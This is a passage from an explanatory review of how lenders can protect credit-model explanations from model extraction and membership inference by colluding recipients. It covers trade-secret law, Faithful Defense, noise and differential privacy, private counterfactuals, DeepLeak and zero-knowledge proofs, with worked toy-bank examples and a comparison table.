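Trade-secret law can apply to people who signed no agreement, such as a rival that knowingly buys an auditor's file, but it allows some ways of discovering a secret. Under the EU's trade secrets directive, people may observe, study, dismantle or test a product to discover a secret if the product is publicly available or lawfully in their possession, unless a valid legal duty prevents them. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act likewise does not treat reverse engineering or independent discovery as improper.

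Ana, Ben and Carla probably break neither law if they work out the bank's rule from their own letters, although it is less clear whether a letter counts as a "product" under the EU rule. An auditor bound by a non-disclosure agreement could not rely on the same exception. Someone who opened accounts under false names probably could not either, because the US Act lists misrepresentation as an improper way to acquire a secret.

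Collecting large amounts of freely available information can also be improper in the United States. In *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), the defendants had used a program to take millions of life-insurance quotes from an online database. A federal appeals court held that taking so many could be unlawful even though anyone could request a quote. The decision would help a model's owner more against coordinated automated querying than against borrowers who share their explanations on a forum.

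Caps and monitoring may give an owner some legal help even when attackers evade them, because the owner has to show that it took reasonable steps to keep its secret. For the same reason, a language model's hidden reasoning is probably easier to protect in court than reasoning the provider shows to every customer.

Both laws leave some room for audits. The EU directive protects people who reveal a trade secret to expose wrongdoing in the public interest. The US Act protects confidential reports of suspected violations of the law to officials or a lawyer, but not publication. An auditor who found the toy bank's excluded district would therefore have some protection if she told a regulator. Volunteers who published only refusal rates would probably not reveal a secret, but they might still give up if the bank's lawyers wrote to them. They use their real names and may be unable to afford a court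 case, so the threat of a lawsuit could easily deter them more than it would deter a foreign competitor.

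## Whether protected explanations stay useful

An owner that cannot stop recipients from comparing explanations can still leave information out, make each explanation apply to fewer people, add noise, or replace some of the disclosure with a mathematical proof. Most of these measures make explanations less useful to honest recipients, and a few hurt honest recipients more than colluders.

### Naming only a few features

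US adverse action notices and most counterfactual explanations name a few features and leave out the rest. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, list protecting trade secrets and preventing gaming among the reasons such explanations are popular. They did not test how much protection firms get. Magara and colleagues found that feature rankings hardly helped copiers, which suggests that a short list without numbers is fairly safe.

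The official commentary on Regulation B suggests two ways to choose the reasons given in a denial notice. A lender can compare the applicant either with people who only just passed or with all applicants, and name the features on which her score fell furthest below that group's average. Neither method gives someone copying the model a point on the decision boundary, but for the same reason neither tells the applicant how far she is from approval. The lender can even write "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short.

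Counterfactuals are more precise, but Barocas and colleagues argue that explanations of both kinds are useful only under four assumptions, which often fail.

One assumption is that people can change the named feature without changing the others. The toy bank told Ana, who had an income of $20,000, debts of $10,000 and one year in work, that an income of $30,000 would have been enough. Suppose the bank counts only years with the current employer. If Ana finds a new job that pays $30,000, her years fall to zero and the bank refuses her again. If she had stayed in her old job for another year and got a raise to $25,000, the bank would have approved her.

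Another assumption is that the training data can show which changes are small. To find the smallest change that would get an applicant approved, a lender has to decide how many dollars of debt are equivalent to a year of employment. It usually bases this on how widely each feature varies among its customers. Two lenders with the same approval rule could therefore give Ana different advice, without either asking which change she would find easier. A lender that treats $10,000 as equivalent to one year would tell her to cut her debts by $6,667, while one that treats $2,500 as equivalent to one year would tell her to work for two more years.

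The lender also has to assume that the advice affects only the loan. An applicant may be about to change jobs for better health insurance when the lender tells him he needs more time with his current employer. If he stays to get the loan, he gives up the better insurance. If the lender instead mentions only income and debts, he may not realise that changing jobs could affect his application.

Finally, the advice assumes that the model stays the same, rewards every step in the suggested direction and gives only a yes or no. Lenders retrain their models, so the rule may change before an applicant reaches the target. A model may favour people with two to four years in a job over people with five, in which case an applicant who waits too long does worse. Loans also differ in price, so an applicant who follows the advice may be approved only for an expensive one.

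The lender makes these choices and can do so in its own interest. It could aim the advice at the interest rate that earns it the most. A counterfactual can also hide the main reason for a decision. If the toy bank's model heavily penalized applicants from one district without rejecting them all, the bank could truthfully tell a woman there that lower debts would have been enough to get the loan.

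Offering several counterfactuals, or a tool for trying out changes, would let applicants choose for themselves. Barocas and colleagues point out that this could reveal enough to reconstruct the model. They want lenders at least to disclose how they generate explanations, but that could also help recipients reconstruct the model, because Otto and colleagues' proof that one counterfactual can reveal a whole linear rule requires the recipient to know how the lender measures distance.

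### True reasons that apply to few people

*Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) presents Faithful Defense, a method designed to make every reason true while revealing little. It works on models made of if-then rules, which refuse anyone who meets all the conditions of at least one rule. Zhong and colleagues say the most common type of financial risk score can be converted into this form.

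Suppose the bank has a rule of refusing everyone whose debts exceed half of their income, and 300 people in the training data meet that condition. If the bank quotes the rule to Ben, anyone who sees his letter learns how the bank treats all 300 and everyone like them. Faithful Defense adds other conditions that Ben meets. His letter might say that the bank refuses renters under 30 whose debts exceed half of their income and who have worked for less than three years. If only 12 of the 300 meet all four conditions, anyone who sees the letter learns only how the bank treats people like those 12.

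An explanation counts as faithful if it includes every condition of a rule that the applicant met. If r is that rule and a is the set of added conditions, the program solves

minimise supp(r ∪ a), with |a| ≤ l

where supp is the number of training records that meet every condition and l is the most conditions the owner will add. Finding the best set can take a long time, so a faster version adds whichever condition excludes the most remaining records and then repeats. It usually takes less than a tenth of a second, and it always excludes at least 63 per cent as many records as the best choice would. If a later applicant fits a letter the bank has already sent, she gets the same conditions, and colluders learn nothing more about the rule from her letter.

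Zhong and colleagues defend the added conditions by noting that the bank could split its rule into one for renters and one for everyone else. Together, the two rules would make the same decisions as the original, and the bank could then quote the one for renters.

This is logically correct, but it does not help Ben, who cannot tell which of the four conditions matters. He might wait until he has worked for three years and be refused again. He might also suspect age discrimination where there is none. US lenders are not allowed to give reasons that played no part in a decision, and a court might not accept that splitting a rule makes renting a reason. Zhong and colleagues would warn applicants that there may be other reasons for the refusal, but Ben needs to know that some of the listed conditions made no difference.

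Faithful Defense deliberately does not advise applicants on what to change. If the bank told Ben that lower debts would change the decision, he would know that the model uses debts. Zhong and colleagues argue that the law requires explanations but not advice, and that applicants often cannot change the relevant features. A model owner in Europe might still prefer counterfactual explanations, because the Court of Justice has suggested they could be sufficient.

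Tests of the method used three public credit datasets with 10,459, 1,000 and 480 records, and allowed the attacker 2,000 queries. Letters with up to three added conditions covered fewer refused applicants than letters that quoted the rule or added conditions at random. On the two larger datasets, the attacker's copies of the model were usually less accurate than copies made using those other letters, and sometimes about as inaccurate as copies made without any explanations. The benefit was less clear on the smallest dataset.

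LIME sometimes protected the model slightly better than Faithful Defense after the first 1,000 queries, but its explanations were often false. When Zhong and colleagues applied LIME's explanations to other people in the largest dataset, the explanations wrongly predicted refusal for about 20 per cent of those the model would have approved, compared with zero for Faithful Defense.

Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who sends enough queries will eventually build an accurate copy, and aim only to slow this down. Colluders might speed up the copying by looking for conditions that their letters share. Suppose a 50-year-old homeowner who has worked for 20 years gets a letter that, like Ben's, lists debts over half of income. Comparing the two letters would suggest that debts alone led to both refusals. None of the attacks in the experiments compared letters in this way. Reusing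 old letters makes the comparison harder, but the bank cannot send Ben's letter to the homeowner because three of its four conditions are false for her.

### Noise that colluders can average away

An owner can also add random errors to the numbers in its explanations. Suppose the toy bank tells 100 recipients the weight on income, which is 2, and adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to each copy. Most recipients see a number between 1.6 and 2.4. If all 100 average their numbers, the standard deviation of the error falls to 0.02. In general, averaging n copies reduces it from σ to σ/√n.

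Colluders therefore remove nine-tenths of the noise, while an honest recipient can remove none of it. To leave 100 colluders with an error of 0.2, the bank would have to give each recipient noise of 2, which is as large as the weight. About one recipient in six would then see a negative number and conclude that a higher income counts against applicants.

The bank can prevent this averaging by computing the noise from the input and a secret key, so that the same input always gets the same noise. An actor who submits one application from 100 accounts then gets the same answer 100 times. But if the actor changes the income by a dollar each time, the noise changes too, unless the bank rounds incomes before computing the noise.

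Fixed noise is less effective against real applicants, because their inputs already differ. If each letter contains a counterfactual with its own error, someone who fits a line to 1,000 letters averages out most of the errors. The bank could instead explain every decision with one slightly wrong set of weights, such as 2.1 and −2.9. Pooling letters could not correct those weights, but a copy built from them would still agree with the bank about most applicants. Some of the bank's letters would also contradict its decisions.

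An applicant who acts on a counterfactual needs any error in it to overstate the change required, but noise restricted in this way can reveal more to colluders. Suppose the bank would approve people with an income of $50,000 if their debts were $20,000 or less, and it tells each of them a random figure between $18,000 and $20,000. Anyone who follows the advice gets the loan, after paying off an average of $1,000 more than necessary. But colluders who know that the bank never gives too high a figure can take the highest one they received, which with 100 letters is typically within about $20 of the true limit. If the noise had the same spread but went in both directions, averaging the figures from 100 letters would leave an error of about $58.

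Experiments also suggest that visibly changing an explanation may not remove the information an attacker uses. In one test that Oksuz and colleagues review, perturbing image explanations changed the accuracy of attackers' copies of the model by at most 0.65 percentage points. In another, the owner added noise to the model's confidence scores but not to its explanations, and attackers who used the explanations could still identify training records with an AUC of 0.872 to 0.885.

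### One privacy budget for all recipients

Differential privacy is a way to choose the amount of noise and prove what it achieves. It limits how much any one training record can affect what the owner releases. If D and D′ are two sets of training data that differ in one person's record, a release M satisfies the definition when, for every set S of possible results,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

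A smaller ε means stronger protection. At ε = 1, a membership inference attack that wrongly labels 1 per cent of non-members as members can correctly identify at most 2.7 per cent of members. At ε = 10, the same formula gives a limit above 100 per cent, so the guarantee does not limit the attack at that error rate.

Privacy loss adds up across releases. If an owner makes k releases at ε each, the total can reach k × ε. A tighter analysis can bring the growth closer to the square root of k if the owner accepts a tiny chance that the guarantee fails, but the total still rises.

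Suppose the toy bank's letters include the average income in its training data, so that applicants can compare themselves with other customers. The bank has 10,000 records and caps incomes at $200,000, so changing one record moves the average by at most $20. Adding noise of about $20 gives ε = 1. If the bank adds fresh noise of that size to each of 10,000 letters, the total ε could reach 10,000, which gives no meaningful protection. To keep the total at 1 by simple addition, the bank would have to limit each letter to ε = 0.0001, which requires noise of about $200,000 per letter.

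The budget has to cover everyone who gets a letter, including people who have not yet applied. Giving each recipient a separate budget of 1 would protect the training records from each recipient alone but not from a group, and the bank does not know which recipients will collude.

The bank can avoid most of this privacy loss by computing the noisy average once and printing the same number in every letter. The total loss is then 1, however many letters it sends. The bank can also protect the whole model by adding noise during training. Explanations computed only from the finished model then add no further privacy loss, and recipients can pool as many as they like without weakening the guarantee. Oksuz and colleagues caution that any other personal data used for the explanations, such as the records of past customers in a SHAP reference set, needs separate protection.

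The guarantee covers the training records, not the decision rule. If the bank trained its model this way and arrived at weights of 2 and −3, it could publish both without affecting the guarantee. Applicants who compared exact counterfactuals could still work out the weights as easily as before. The guarantee also does not protect the applicant whose case is being explained, since her record may not be in the training data.

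Protecting explanations can hurt honest recipients. Training with noise may move the decision boundary and make advice harder to follow, and Oksuz and colleagues report a study in which it substantially damaged the model's accuracy and its explanations. Nguyen and colleagues note that techniques for extracting private information could also reveal that an owner had used someone's data without permission, which strong privacy protection would hide.

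*Privacy Implications of Explainable AI in Data-Driven Systems* (Ezzeddine, 2024), a plan for doctoral research, lists as open questions whether owners should protect the model or only the explanations, and how well differential privacy works once they release explanations.

### Private counterfactuals

In *Knowledge Distillation-Based Model Extraction Attack using GAN-based Private Counterfactual Explanations*, Ezzeddine, Ayoub and Giordano (2024) protected the generator that produces the explanations, a neural network that learns to turn an applicant's record into a realistic one that would get a different decision. During training, they limited how much each example could change the generator and added noise to the combined changes.

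The attacker in Oksuz and colleagues' experiment knew nothing about the training data. It sent the target model 1,000 random inputs, collected the counterfactuals and trained a small network to imitate both the target's decisions and its probabilities. They report that ordinary counterfactuals improved the copy, but that with private ones its agreement with the target fell back towards the level it reached without counterfactuals.

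Differential privacy does not guarantee that a copied model will be worse. The noise probably had that effect here by making the generator less exact about where decisions change. An owner therefore cannot use ε to work out how many counterfactuals a copier would need. The attack also used random inputs, so it does not show what refused applicants could learn from their own cases.

The generator has an advantage over adding fresh noise to each letter, because its privacy loss occurs only during training and does not grow with the number of recipients. But Ezzeddine and colleagues trained the classifier in the ordinary way, so the generator's guarantee does not cover what the classifier's outputs reveal about its training data. They also found that privacy lowered the quality of the counterfactuals, judged by criteria such as realism and whether people could act on them. A borrower could therefore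 receive advice that is impossible to follow or does not lead to approval.

### Hardened feature attributions

In *DeepLeak*, Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026) tried, without retraining the model, to hide which records were in its training data. They tested 15 explanation methods on three image datasets. For methods with adjustable settings, they searched for settings that leaked less, such as dividing each image into fewer, larger pieces. For the others, they capped extreme attribution scores, then set weak ones to zero, then added noise.

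They measured leakage as the share of training images an attacker could identify while wrongly flagging only one in 1,000 other images. They report that the changes cut leakage by 46.5 to 95 per cent and reduced utility by an average of at most 3.3 per cent. With SHAP on pictures of traffic signs, the share fell from 28.8 to 0.3 per cent. With Anchors, a method that lists conditions sufficient for an output, it fell from 80.8 per cent to zero on the traffic signs, but only from 43 to 20 per cent on a set of small photographs in 100 categories.

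Utility here means stability, or how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. A bank that sent every applicant the same reason would get a perfect score, so the result does not show that the protected explanations help anyone understand a decision. The 3.3 per cent figure also appears to be an average over only the eight combinations of method and dataset, out of 45, in which stability got worse. The largest loss was 8.4 per cent, and stability improved in most of the other combinations.

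Ben Hmida and colleagues also compared DeepLeak's changes with differentially private training, which reduced the models' performance by 2.5 to 10 per cent. Neither approach leaked less in every case. The private models used an ε of 8 to 10, which is too large for the formal guarantee to limit an attacker's success at a false-positive rate of one in 1,000, so any protection at that rate was shown only by experiment. DeepLeak's changes have no formal guarantee. The main experiments did not include an attacker who averages several noisy explanations of the same image, as colluders would try to do.

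### Proof in place of disclosure

Applicants sometimes compare letters because they do not trust the owner to give its real reasons. A zero-knowledge proof could reduce this need. It is a cryptographic method for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

The bank first publishes a commitment to its model, a short string computed from the weights. Nobody can recover the weights from the string, and the bank cannot later substitute other weights that match it. With each decision, the bank sends an explanation and a proof that the decision and the explanation came from the committed model, the applicant's data and a stated method. Software acting for the applicant checks the proof against the commitment.

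In *ExpProof*, Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) designed such proofs for versions of LIME and tested them on neural networks and random forests. LIME varies the input at random, so the proof also has to cover the random choices. Otherwise, an owner could run LIME repeatedly until it produced a convenient explanation. For the neural networks, producing a proof took up to about a minute and a half, and checking one took a fraction of a second. At a minute and a half each, one machine would need about ten days to produce proofs for 10,000 refusals. A bank could manage this, but a service that explains millions of decisions a day would find it much harder.

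A proof could have helped in CK's dispute over her phone contract. If the law had required a proof that her favourable explanation and the operator's unfavourable assessment came from the same model and data, the company could not have produced it.

A proof would confirm only that the bank ran LIME correctly, and LIME can still give a misleading reason. The proof also cannot show that the bank's information about the applicant is accurate, that the training data were sound or that the model is fair. The toy bank could commit to a model that excludes one district and produce a valid proof for every letter it sent there.

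A proof reveals nothing beyond the explanation, but recipients who pool their explanations still learn as much as they would without it. Those trying to copy the model may even benefit, because the proof shows that the bank has not altered the answers. A bank that adds noise would have to announce how it does so and include that step in the proof.

Recipients still have one good reason to compare what they received. A dishonest bank could commit to two models and show each group of applicants a different commitment. Publishing a single commitment where everyone can see it would prevent this.

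### The measures compared

| Measure | Asset protected | Resistance to pooling | Cost to the recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a few features | The model | Probably high for reasons without numbers, low for exact counterfactuals | Little guidance, or advice that fails when its assumptions do |
| Faithful Defense | The model | Moderate: it slows copying, but shared conditions may stand out | True statements that include irrelevant conditions, and no advice |
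| Fresh noise for each recipient | The model or training records, depending on what the noise covers | Low: averaging n copies divides the error by √n | Every recipient gets the full error |
| Noise fixed for each input | The same as for fresh noise | High against repeated inputs, low against many different cases | The same error, but consistent answers |
| Differentially private training | Training records | High: further explanations from the model cost nothing extra | A less accurate model and possibly worse advice |
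| Private counterfactuals | Records used to train the generator, and partly the model | Less copying in a test with 1,000 queries, but no guarantee for the model | Less realistic or less practical advice |
| DeepLeak's changes | Training records | Not tested | Little loss of stability, unknown loss of usefulness |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Honesty of the explanation, with the weights kept secret | None beyond that of the explanation itself | Some delay, and reliance on software to check the proof |
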